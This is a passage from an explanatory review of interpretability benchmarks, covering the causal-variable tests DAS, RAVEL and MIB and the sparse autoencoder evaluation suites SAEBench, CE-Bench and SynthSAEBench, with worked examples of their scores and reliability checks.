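Suppose "is" was 20 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 5 times as likely as "is" afterwards. The effect is then log(20 × 5) ≈ 4.6. A swap that does nothing scores 0. The overall score is the largest effect for any word at each layer, averaged over all layers, because information that reaches the output has to be somewhere in the residual stream at every layer.

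In the largest model they tested, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS had an average effect of 9.95. The average effect was 3.42 for a linear probe, which is a classifier trained to use the internal vector to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. It was 2.91 for the difference between the average vectors of the two kinds, 1.81 for the first principal component and 0.01 for a random direction.

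The researchers suspected that DAS might be creating some of this effect instead of finding it, so they added control tasks with arbitrary answers. For example, where the model normally chooses between "he" and "she", DAS had to make it choose between "dog" and "give". These words have no connection to a person's gender, but DAS often made the model produce them. When the effect on the control tasks was subtracted, DAS scored 2.48, below the probe's 3.79. DAS also had an effect in an untrained model.

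Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. But the control is easier for the probe. A probe learns only to separate two groups of sentences, so new answer words don't change its direction, and it can't learn the arbitrary task.

### Does anything else change?

Intervening on a direction can switch the answer to one question but also disturb the answers to many others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with entities that have several attributes. The entities include Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects, occupations and 3,552 cities. Each city is listed with its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

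Suppose a method claims to have found the feature for a city's continent. The researcher takes its value from a sentence about Tokyo and puts it into two prompts about Paris. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". *Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute whose answer changes as it should, and *Iso* is the share of prompts about other attributes whose answer stays the same. The final score is their average:

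Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

Swapping the whole vector can score well on Cause but badly on Iso, and swapping nothing does the reverse, so a method can get about 0.5 without separating anything.

Huang and colleagues also test whether features work on cities or, in a separate version, prompt wordings that were not in the training data. On Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the best method was a variant of DAS that they trained to change the target attribute while preserving the others. A perfect score may be impossible even for a perfect method. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so a model might not store the two separately.

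### The results in MIB

MIB uses part of RAVEL and adds other tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original question has choices A to D with the right answer fourth, and the counterfactual has choices P to S with the right answer second. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original question, while swapping in the counterfactual's letter should make it answer Q.

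The table gives the IIA in per cent at the best layer, followed by the average over all layers in brackets.

| Method | Llama, answer position | Llama, continent | Llama, country | Llama, carry | Gemma, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 (77) | 83 (75) | 64 (58) | 65 (54) | 35 (31) |
| Mask, raw dimensions | 73 (66) | 80 (68) | 59 (53) | 58 (47) | 43 (33) |
| Mask, PCA | 74 (53) | 74 (62) | 54 (48) | 56 (37) | 44 (32) |
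| Mask, SAE features | 65 (58) | 72 (64) | 57 (50) | 55 (38) | 44 (32) |
| Full vector | 68 (46) | 62 (53) | 53 (47) | 45 (35) | 35 (29) |

The clearest success is in finding the position of the answer. In Gemma, DAS isolated this variable in the middle layers at the letter of the correct choice, and then at the last token, as one would expect if the model finds the position first and looks up the letter later. The answer letter is a weaker test at the best layer. Swapping the full vector scores 100% for the letter in both Gemma and Llama, but the swap has to work at the last token of the last layer, because that vector determines the next word.

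DAS does best on nearly every variable, but it is trained directly on the quantity that the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues don't find its lead surprising and treat DAS as a ceiling for methods that learn features without a causal model. Atticus Geiger co-authored DAS, RAVEL and MIB, so the method and the tests are based on the same idea of what a good feature is.

MIB also returns to the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which seem to carry both the place and the name of the person who is giving. Mueller and colleagues fitted a simple formula for the effect of reversing either one:

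logit difference ≈ 0.05 + 2.01 × place + 0.77 × name,

where each signal is 1 normally and −1 after an intervention reverses it. They then tried every combination of whole heads. The place fitted best in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together, and they assigned the name to head 8.10, although 7.9 alone did equally well. Learning directions within the heads with DAS reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for the place and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. The remaining errors are still large. An error of 2.20 corresponds to about 1.5 logits, while reversing the place should shift the logit difference by 4.

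### The missing carry

Mueller and colleagues describe the results for the carry as no better than chance in Gemma and see only faint signs of success in Llama. Even Llama's 65% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method can pass some of the test pairs without finding the carry. Half of the pairs are random sums. In the other half, the two sums differ in the carry but have much else in common, as with 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Setting the carry to 0 in the first sum gives 82, which is also the answer to the second. A method can therefore pass on this pair by copying the tens digit of the answer.

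This probably happened with DAS. It seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers when the pairs were matched this way, but Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure" on random pairs. A swap that does nothing would get about half the random pairs right, since half of them have the same carry.

The failure has several possible explanations:

- The models may not use a carry. They could add numbers in some way that has no step corresponding to the one people learn at school.
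- The carry may exist but not lie along fixed directions. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that recurrent networks can store sequences in a non-linear form, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that something similar could be true here.
- The researchers may have looked in the wrong place. They searched only at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so its calculation may be spread over more tokens than Llama's.
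- The methods may need better settings, because the team didn't tune them exhaustively.

A low score doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Researchers could test whether the method is too weak by running it on a network of similar size trained to use a carry. MIB has a network with a planted circuit, but only in its other track.

### Why sparse autoencoders did not help

In MIB, a mask on a network's raw dimensions matched variables better than sparse autoencoder features did, even though sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate the concepts that overlap in those dimensions. Mueller and colleagues tested both methods on 16 combinations of model and variable, and the mask on raw dimensions had the higher average over layers in every one, by 1 to 14 points.

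One likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder never reproduces a vector exactly. Huang and colleagues had warned that this makes interventions with it less faithful to the model. MIB adds the missing part back, but always from the original input, so any information about the variable in this part stays the same when the researcher swaps the features. The variable may also be spread across many SAE features, since training does not encourage an SAE to give each variable in a researcher's causal model its own feature.

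SAE features may also have trailed on the simple multiple-choice questions because the mask had to choose among thousands of them with only about 100 questions to learn from. But SAE features trailed by similar margins on the science questions, which provide many more examples. On RAVEL, the gap was only 1 to 4 points.

Mueller and colleagues rank SAE features below every other choice except the full vector, with simple multiple choice as a notable exception. Their own results are better for SAE features than this suggests, because SAE features also average higher than principal components on all six combinations from RAVEL.

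These results are evidence against using the two public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find variables that a researcher has already specified. They are much weaker evidence about the main purpose of SAEs, which is to suggest features that nobody has thought of yet. DAS can't do this because it needs a causal model first. The tests also cover SAEs for only two models, and a different collection might do better.

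### Entries that beat DAS

One team, Hirlimann, Liu and colleagues, entered the variable track of the 2025 shared task with two extensions of DAS, according to Arad and colleagues. The first passes the features through a small neural network during training, so that the method can learn combinations that no single direction captures. The second, which they call orthogonal, uses only a squashing function (tanh).

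| Method | Llama, continent | Llama, country | Llama, language | Llama, answer position | Llama, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 (75) | 64 (58) | 70 (63) | 91 (77) | 65 (54) |
| Orthogonal | 89 (84) | 79 (70) | 79 (72) | – | 65 (53) |
| Small network | 89 (83) | 78 (70) | 79 (72) | 94 (81) | – |

The gains on RAVEL are large, up to 15 points at the best layer. Arad and colleagues describe significant gains across tasks and models, but the orthogonal version did no better than plain DAS on the carry. The more complex method also had hardly any advantage over the simpler one.

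Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear featurizers can be powerful enough to find features that aren't in the model. It is unclear how far this warning applies to the two entries. They describe the small network as part of training only. If so, the features in the final test may have been ordinary directions, and the entries may just have found better ones.

### Finding a variable that isn't there

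The warning refers to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which proves that if a featurizer can be any reversible function, practically any causal model of a task will match any network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different internal vectors and that some internal vector exists for every possible output.

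If every input produces a distinct vector, a complex enough featurizer can map each vector back to its input. It can then define new coordinates in which each swap produces a vector that makes the network give the required answer. The match is perfect, but the featurizer does most of the computation.

A proof that such a function exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task of identifying indirect objects. The variable was whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. With a non-linear featurizer, they reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

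The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A featurizer with eight layers matched the causal model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Featurizers with one or two layers did so only later in training. With a linear featurizer, the kind DAS uses, the match roughly tracked the model's own task accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

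Non-linear featurizers can also hide real differences between a network's layers. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to output "true" when the inputs matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear features, the variables for whether each pair matched were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones. This difference disappeared with non-linear features, so the results no longer gave evidence of where the network handles the comparisons.

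Two results limit the practical implications of this finding. In the same experiment, even the non-linear featurizer reached only about 50% accuracy for a causal model that stored a copy of the first input. Sutter and colleagues think a larger featurizer would have succeeded. More importantly, the indirect object featurizer had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training, because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order.

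Restricting the search to linear features avoids the theorem but solves only part of the problem. In CausalGym, DAS had already produced effects in an untrained model, and Sutter and colleagues' linear featurizer sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Some variables may also have a non-linear form, which a linear method would miss.

### Controls that could tell the difference

A high IIA could mean that the network has the variable or that the featurizer has supplied it. The two cases should lead to different results in further tests:

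| Control | Network has the variable | Featurizer supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same featurizer on a copy of the network with random weights | accuracy is much lower | accuracy stays high |
| Replace the answers with arbitrary words | little effect | the effect remains |
| Test on new names or cities | accuracy holds up | accuracy falls |
| Try simpler featurizers | a simple one does nearly as well | only a complex one works |
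| Build a network that does the task without the variable | the method finds nothing there | the method still "finds" it |

The test has to use names that were held out of training, as RAVEL does with its cities. New sentences alone aren't enough, because Sutter and colleagues' featurizers did well on them as long as the names had appeared in training.

The comparison with random weights is easy to run and would catch the most obvious failures, but it can't be used as a simple pass/fail test. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the two smallest Pythia models matched the causal model less well after full training than before it. They suspect that these models' vectors had become so similar to one another that the featurizer could no longer extract the information it needed.

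Simplicity is harder to use as a control because nobody knows how complex a featurizer should be. Researchers who trained probes on language models argued for years about how complex a probe should be. They proposed penalties for complexity and tests of how much a probe can memorize, but never agreed on a standard. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear features for the order of the names, since the linear score follows what the model can do, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

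The most direct test would be to run the method on a network built without the variable. Researchers could compile two addition programs into networks, one that uses a carry and one that looks up each sum in a table, and run the same method on both. If the method also reported a carry in the lookup-table network, that carry would come from the method rather than the network.

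## Evaluation suites for sparse autoencoders

MIB's tests start from a variable that a researcher has already named, whereas people use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for new variables. Researchers first judged SAEs by their training goals, which are to reconstruct a model's activations accurately and to use only a few active directions at a time. Meeting these goals doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds useful concepts, so since 2024 several groups have built tests that use outside knowledge about what it should find.

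### The first scores

Researchers usually call an SAE's learned directions latents, which leaves open whether they are features. The older scores are:

- *Reconstruction error*: the average squared distance between the original vector and the SAE's copy.
- *L0*: the average number of latents active on a token. Researchers mostly use SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200.
- *Loss recovered*: how well the network still predicts the next token when the copy replaces the original vector.

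Loss recovered compares the copy with a vector of zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the copy) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when its activations are replaced with zeros, and is 2.4 when they are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The score is then (12 − 2.4) / (12 − 2) = 0.96. Zeros raise the loss so much that the score stays close to 1 even when the reconstruction causes a sizeable increase.

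### How a good copy can hide poor concepts

Suppose a network represents "Mary" as (1, 0) and "Lily" as (1, 1), where the first number stands for "female name" and the second for "Lily". Both of these dictionaries copy the two vectors perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active on "Mary" | Active on "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) for female names, (0, 1) for Lily | 1 | 2 |
| B | (1, 0) for female names except Lily, (1, 1) for Lily | 1 | 1 |

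Dictionary B has the lower L0, so it does better on the older scores, but anyone who uses its first latent to detect female names will miss "Lily". This problem is called feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports this case in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one responded to "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

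In feature splitting, a general latent can disappear completely, leaving latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In feature composition, an SAE merges independent concepts. For example, four latents can represent red and blue triangles and squares if there is one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. Four latents for combinations such as "red triangle" can represent the same objects with only one active at a time, so training favours them, even though no latent then represents red on its own.

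In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents assigns each input its own latent. This SAE would reconstruct every input perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would explain nothing.

### Chess and Othello boards

Board games provide a ready-made list of concepts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used one small language model trained on 16 million chess games and another trained on 20 million Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier researchers had read the positions of the pieces from the models' internal vectors. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, chess has 768 possible facts such as "there is a white knight on f3", while Othello has 128.

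The researchers trained over 500 SAEs for each game and scored them on two measures. For *coverage*, they found the latent that best detects each fact and averaged these latents' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For *board reconstruction*, they selected the latents whose activation correctly indicates a particular piece on a particular square at least 95% of the time, then used them together to fill in boards from 1,000 new games.

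| Best result | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes were trained on the correct board states, so their scores show that the information is present. The SAEs captured most of it, but rarely with one latent per piece. Latents that respond to common arrangements of several pieces would produce this pattern. Such a latent is good evidence for each piece in its arrangement but misses the same piece in other arrangements.

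SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents scored equally well on the older metrics, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones did better on the new metrics, coverage and reconstruction. However, the new metrics don't count real features that are missing from the researchers' list, and nobody has a comparable list for English.

### A supervised dictionary for the indirect object task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference dictionary for one language task. They described each sentence by the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two comes first. At each place in the circuit, they approximated the internal vector as

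average vector + *u*(recipient is Mary) + *u*(giver is John) + *u*(recipient comes first).

Each *u* is the average vector over all sentences with that property, minus the overall average. To change the recipient from Mary to Alice, a researcher subtracts Mary's *u* and adds Alice's. The researchers compared such edits with swapping in the whole vector from a sentence that has the new property. When they edited the recipient or the order, the two interventions led to the same next token more than 80% of the time.

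SAEs gave less control. Those trained on sentences from the task could change the order and, to a small extent, the recipient, but they needed more edits. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more edits for a noticeable effect, and did about as well as task SAEs with randomly fixed directions. Yet both kinds of trained SAE had many latents with clear interpretations, and these interpretations matched what Wang and colleagues had said about the heads. Interpretable latents may therefore still give little control over a model.

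The study also found two faults in the SAEs trained on the task. In one name mover head, both names affected the output, but the SAEs learned latents for recipients and hardly any for givers. The recipients' vectors were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, more latents for givers appeared. The names can appear in only two orders, but the SAEs spread this information over ten or more latents that had no clear meaning. In a toy model, the researchers showed that many partly random latents can achieve a lower training loss than the two correct ones, so better training wouldn't necessarily fix this.

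Makelov and colleagues tested one task in one model and didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively. Their method also needs a task that people already understand in detail, which makes it hard to extend.

### SAEBench's eight scores

SAEBench applies eight tests to each SAE, which together take about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after some initial preparation. Four of them need only a short description:

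| Score | Input | Computation | What a high score should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | web text | the formula above, reported with L0 | the copy keeps what the network needs |
| Automated interpretability | 1,000 latents and texts that activate them | a language model describes each latent, then uses the description to guess which of 14 passages activate it | people can understand the latents |
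| RAVEL | facts about cities and Nobel laureates | the average of Cause and Iso after swapping selected latents | different attributes have different latents |
| Unlearning | questions on dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects | the fall in biology accuracy when latents typical of biology texts take negative values | researchers can remove one area of knowledge and keep the rest |

The interpretability and unlearning scores need careful interpretation. In the interpretability test, ten of the 14 passages are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. For unlearning, the program tries 16 settings, discards those that reduce accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and reports the best remaining result. The main model, Gemma-2, performed well enough to be tested on only one of the existing unlearning datasets.

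### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures whether a single latent, or a few of them, can detect a known concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, a review is positive or a document is in French. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The procedure is:

1. Average each latent's activation over all the tokens in a text.
2. Pick the *k* latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
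3. Train a simple classifier that sees only these *k* numbers, and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

Karvonen and colleagues use *k* = 1, 2 and 5 and focus on 1. A high score should mean that the SAE has a separate latent for the concept, even though its training used no labels for it. All SAEs clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a classifier that uses individual values from the residual stream, but the differences between SAEs were small and noisy. The test may also fail to detect absorption, because a latent that fails to activate on a few words can still have a high average activation over a whole text.

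### Feature absorption

The absorption test looks for such gaps using the first letters of words. Its inputs are the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters. For each letter, the researchers train a probe on the model's own vectors to get a direction **p** for, say, "starts with S". They then find the SAE's main latent for that letter and, to allow for ordinary splitting, add further latents if each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

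For each test word that the probe classifies correctly, they measure how much each active latent contributes along **p**. If the main latents account for less than the model's vector does, and other latents make up some of the difference, then

absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents).

Suppose that for the word "snake", the main latent contributes 1 along **p** and a latent for snakes contributes 3. Absorption is then 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The benchmark averages this fraction over all words and reports 1 minus the average, so a high score should mean that general latents respond to the words they are meant to cover.

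Chanin and colleagues, who first described absorption, also checked whether the absorbing latents affected the model's spelling. SAEBench omits this check because, in later layers, the information has already moved to another token. Its test therefore works at every layer but doesn't show that absorption affects the model's behaviour. With the published settings, any other latent that contributes along **p**, however little, counts as absorbing, so some of the measured absorption may be accidental overlap.

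### Removing a spurious correlation

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves another intact. It automates a procedure by Marks and colleagues in which a person chose the latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues developed SCR in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), using short biographies of professors and nurses. They trained a classifier to tell the professions apart on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned a mixture of profession and gender.

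The researchers next rank the latents by their effect on a separate probe for gender. They set the top *k* latents to zero and test the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The score is

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone − accuracy before).

In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the biased classifier's accuracy was 72% for profession and 77% for gender. With the best SAE, accuracy rose to 91% for profession and fell to 52% for gender, which is almost chance. If a classifier trained on profession alone reached 95% (an invented figure), the score would be the 19-point gain for profession divided by the 23-point gap between 72% and 95%, or about 0.83. In Gemma-2, the classifier relied mostly on profession, so the researchers removed profession and measured the improvement for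 gender.

A high score should mean that a small set of latents contains all of the unwanted concept and little of the wanted one. SAEBench reports results mainly for *k* = 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect. Setting latents to zero is a demanding test because any part of the unwanted concept that the chosen latents miss stays in the vector. By contrast, forcing a few latents to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others.

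### Disturbing one probe at a time

SCR needs data with two labels that can be correlated. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only texts sorted into several classes, such as the biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The researchers train a probe for each class, find the latents that contribute most to it, set them to zero and measure the accuracy of all five probes:

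TPP = average fall for the class whose latents they removed − average fall for the other classes.

If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe from 95% to 70% and the others by 2 points on average, the dentist class contributes 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. A high score should mean that each class has its own latents. (The formula printed in SAEBench has the opposite sign, but the text makes the intention clear.)

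An SAE can score well on TPP without learning any concepts. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE did relatively well when no language model checked the selected latents, probably because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once. SAEBench also omits this check. Its TPP scores are highest for SAEs with an L0 above 400, while SCR, a very similar test, shows no such pattern. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs merge concepts, but the untrained SAE's result suggests that density itself may also raise TPP scores.

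SAEs for a Pythia model with random weights also got higher TPP scores than SAEs for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores, because probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with. The trained model's SAEs scored higher on SCR and sparse probing, as one would hope.

### Comparing seven architectures

The benchmark's developers trained over 200 SAEs on the same data in the same order. They used a middle layer of Gemma-2 and of a small Pythia model, dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and a wide range of L0. The seven architectures mainly differ in how they keep the number of active latents low:

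- *ReLU*, the original design, penalizes the total activity of the latents.
- *P-annealing* changes this penalty during training until it comes closer to counting active latents.
- *Gated* SAEs decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.
- *JumpReLU* learns an activation threshold for each latent.
- *TopK* keeps a fixed number of latents for each token.
- *BatchTopK* fixes only the average number over many tokens.
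- *Matryoshka* SAEs, named after the nested dolls, add smaller dictionaries inside a BatchTopK SAE.

A Matryoshka SAE copies each vector several times, using only the first *m*₁ latents, then the first *m*₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training adds up the squared errors of all the copies. In the example with names, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent (1, 0). If this latent is inactive on "Lily", whose vector is (1, 1), the small copy is (0, 0) and the squared error is 2. If it is active, the copy is (1, 0) and the error is 1. The full dictionary can copy "Lily" perfectly in either case, but the error of the small copy pushes training to keep the general latent active.

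Among SAEs with 65,000 latents and a low L0 on Gemma-2, Matryoshka came fifth of seven on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. But in the usual range of L0 it did best on five of the eight scores: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. A researcher who had relied on the older scores would have rejected Matryoshka. The order of Gated and p-annealing SAEs also depends on the score, with Gated better on loss recovered and p-annealing better on absorption.

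Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for all architectures. But absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most architectures also did worse on SCR. The SCR pattern persisted when the researchers removed more latents, so removing a smaller share of a larger dictionary doesn't fully explain it. Matryoshka generally improved on SCR, and in one of the paper's analyses ReLU did too, from a much lower level. Among the public GemmaScope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, larger ones also did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

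Some of Matryoshka's success was to be expected. Its developers designed it to prevent absorption, and Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both its paper and SAEBench. The results on SCR and RAVEL are better evidence, because those tests don't measure absorption directly. But on SCR, Matryoshka had no advantage in the smaller Pythia model, and often had none in Gemma-2 above an L0 of 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the Pythia model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee that different runs will learn the same useful latents.

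SAEBench gives researchers a common set of tests but no overall ranking of SAEs. Its developers argue that any combined score would need arbitrary weights, since users want different things from an SAE. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, because no single value was best for all tasks. They also acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several tests.

### Dropping the language-model judge

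Using a language model to judge latents costs money, and its answers may vary between runs. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) replaces the judge with 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, the first story describes a powerful computer that solves the world's problems, and the second describes a useless device that can't add two numbers. GPT-4.1 wrote the stories but isn't needed to score an SAE.

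For each pair, let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the latents' average activations on the two stories. The contrastive score *C* is the largest difference between *V*₁ and *V*₂ for any latent. The independence score *I* is the largest difference between *V*₁ + *V*₂ and its average over all pairs. The final score is

*C* + *I* − 0.25 × *S*,

where *S* is a sparsity measure that apparently rises with the number of active latents. High scores should mean that some latents respond to the contrast and to the particular subject. Since the score uses only the most responsive latent each time, it says little about the thousands of others.

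Gulko and colleagues compared their ranking of 48 SAEs with the ranking by automated interpretability, one of SAEBench's eight scores, and got a rank correlation of 0.708. They chose the weight of their sparsity term, 0.25, to maximize agreement on these same SAEs. Without that term the correlation was 0.554, so part of the agreement comes from L0, a sparsity measure researchers already had. Even with the term, the two benchmarks rank 23% of pairs of SAEs in the opposite order. The comparison of architectures left out Matryoshka, the most interesting case, because it had no published score.

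### What agreement between two scores can establish

A correlation of about 0.7 is good evidence that CE-Bench can serve as a quick first filter for similar SAEs, which is how its developers recommend using it. It is much weaker evidence that CE-Bench measures interpretability. Suppose SAEBench's judge itself had a correlation of 0.7 with the true quality of SAEs. The correlation between CE-Bench and true quality could then be anywhere in the range

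0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51,

or from about zero to one. To narrow this range, researchers need to compare CE-Bench with something closer to the quality they want, such as people's judgements or known features. SAEBench's judge has some support of this kind, since an earlier study found that language models' judgements in a similar test correlated with people's.

Two scores can also agree because both miss the same fault. CE-Bench and SAEBench's judge both give higher scores to larger dictionaries, although absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow. Neither would be likely to detect a case of absorption such as a latent for female names that doesn't activate on "Lily". CE-Bench uses the strongest response, and SAEBench's judge is given passages that activate the latent and a few random ones, which will rarely mention Lily.

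## Whether the sparse autoencoder scores can be trusted

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) directly tested six of SAEBench's scores: sparse probing, sae-probes (a newer version of sparse probing), TPP, SCR, automated interpretability and RAVEL. He co-wrote SAEBench, so he had no obvious interest in finding fault with it. He left out absorption, which measures one particular fault, and unlearning, which needs a different kind of model.

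The audit makes three checks:

- Score the same SAE several times with different random seeds. The result should hardly change.
- Score SAEs at many points during training. The scores should rise, and they should separate different SAEs by more than they fluctuate.
- Score SAEs trained on synthetic data, for which researchers can calculate the true quality. Better SAEs should get higher scores.

### Scoring one autoencoder five times

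Computing a SAEBench score involves random choices, such as which latents to describe or which texts to use. Chanin computed every score for a GemmaScope SAE with about 65,000 latents, using five different seeds. The last column below gives the smallest score difference that would count as reliable between two SAEs, each scored once.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Smallest reliable difference |
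|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

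The smallest reliable difference is

2.78 × √2 × standard deviation ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation.

The √2 accounts for the variation in both SAEs' scores, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence when the standard deviation comes from five runs. For TPP with 50 latents removed, this gives 0.083, nearly as large as the average score.

The 23% figure is the worst case for this setting. On three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama, the noise was between 5.7% and 18%. Relative noise also looks large whenever the average is close to zero. Still, researchers often use these scores to choose between SAEs that differ only slightly, and a single TPP run is too noisy for that.

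The most consistent scores were RAVEL and sae-probes. SAEBench's developers added sae-probes after publishing the benchmark. It works like sparse probing but uses 113 datasets instead of five, so the peculiarities of any one dataset affect the score less. It also tunes the classifier's settings on held-out data.

### Following the scores during training

For the second check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2 and scored them repeatedly during the 1.5 billion tokens of training. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved with training. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the program removed up to 10 latents, but fell for all four when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting from 2 to 500 latents. With 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, their SCR scores fell by 0.065 and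 0.033 per billion tokens.

A score that falls during training isn't necessarily wrong, because training could make an SAE worse in some respects. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that absorption increases with longer training. But an SAE near the start of its training is unlikely to be better overall than the finished one.

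The number of removed latents may explain part of the fall. If training concentrates a concept in fewer latents, removing 50 or 500 will also remove many that represent other things, and a better SAE could get a lower score. This would fit TPP's rise when few latents are removed and its fall when many are. But it wouldn't explain why SCR fell for the BatchTopK SAEs even when the program removed only two latents.

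Chanin then tried a harder comparison, between four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they used at each training step. He trained each variant with three seeds. Most tests give a separate score for each number of latents, so he had 34 scores in total. For each score, he measured how much the variant, the training seed and the point in training each contributed to the variation. In simulations with pure noise, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in 1,000 trials.

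Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four of the seven are basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent and sae-probes with five latents. On nine scores, a different variant came out best for each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the 13 or so expected by chance, since three random picks from four variants would all differ 37.5% of the time.

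Nobody knows whether these four variants differ in quality. If they are equally good, a reliable score should not separate them. Ranking them by reconstruction error gave the same order for every seed, but reconstruction error had already proved a poor guide to whether latents match concepts. Still, the result shows that when someone runs SAEBench once to choose between similar SAEs, the winner will often depend on the seed.

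### A synthetic model with known features

The third check needs data with known features. Like the researchers who planted circuits in networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, began by writing the answer. Their benchmark doesn't use a language model. A program generates vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 fixed directions, one for each feature:

1. Draw a random number for each feature from a normal distribution, with slight correlations between features. A feature becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold. For a feature that should be active 10% of the time, the threshold is 1.28. The intended frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%.
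2. Give each active feature a random strength.
3. Apply a hierarchy. The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. It switches off any feature whose parent is inactive and keeps at most one of several siblings, in the way that "dog" requires "animal" and excludes "bird".
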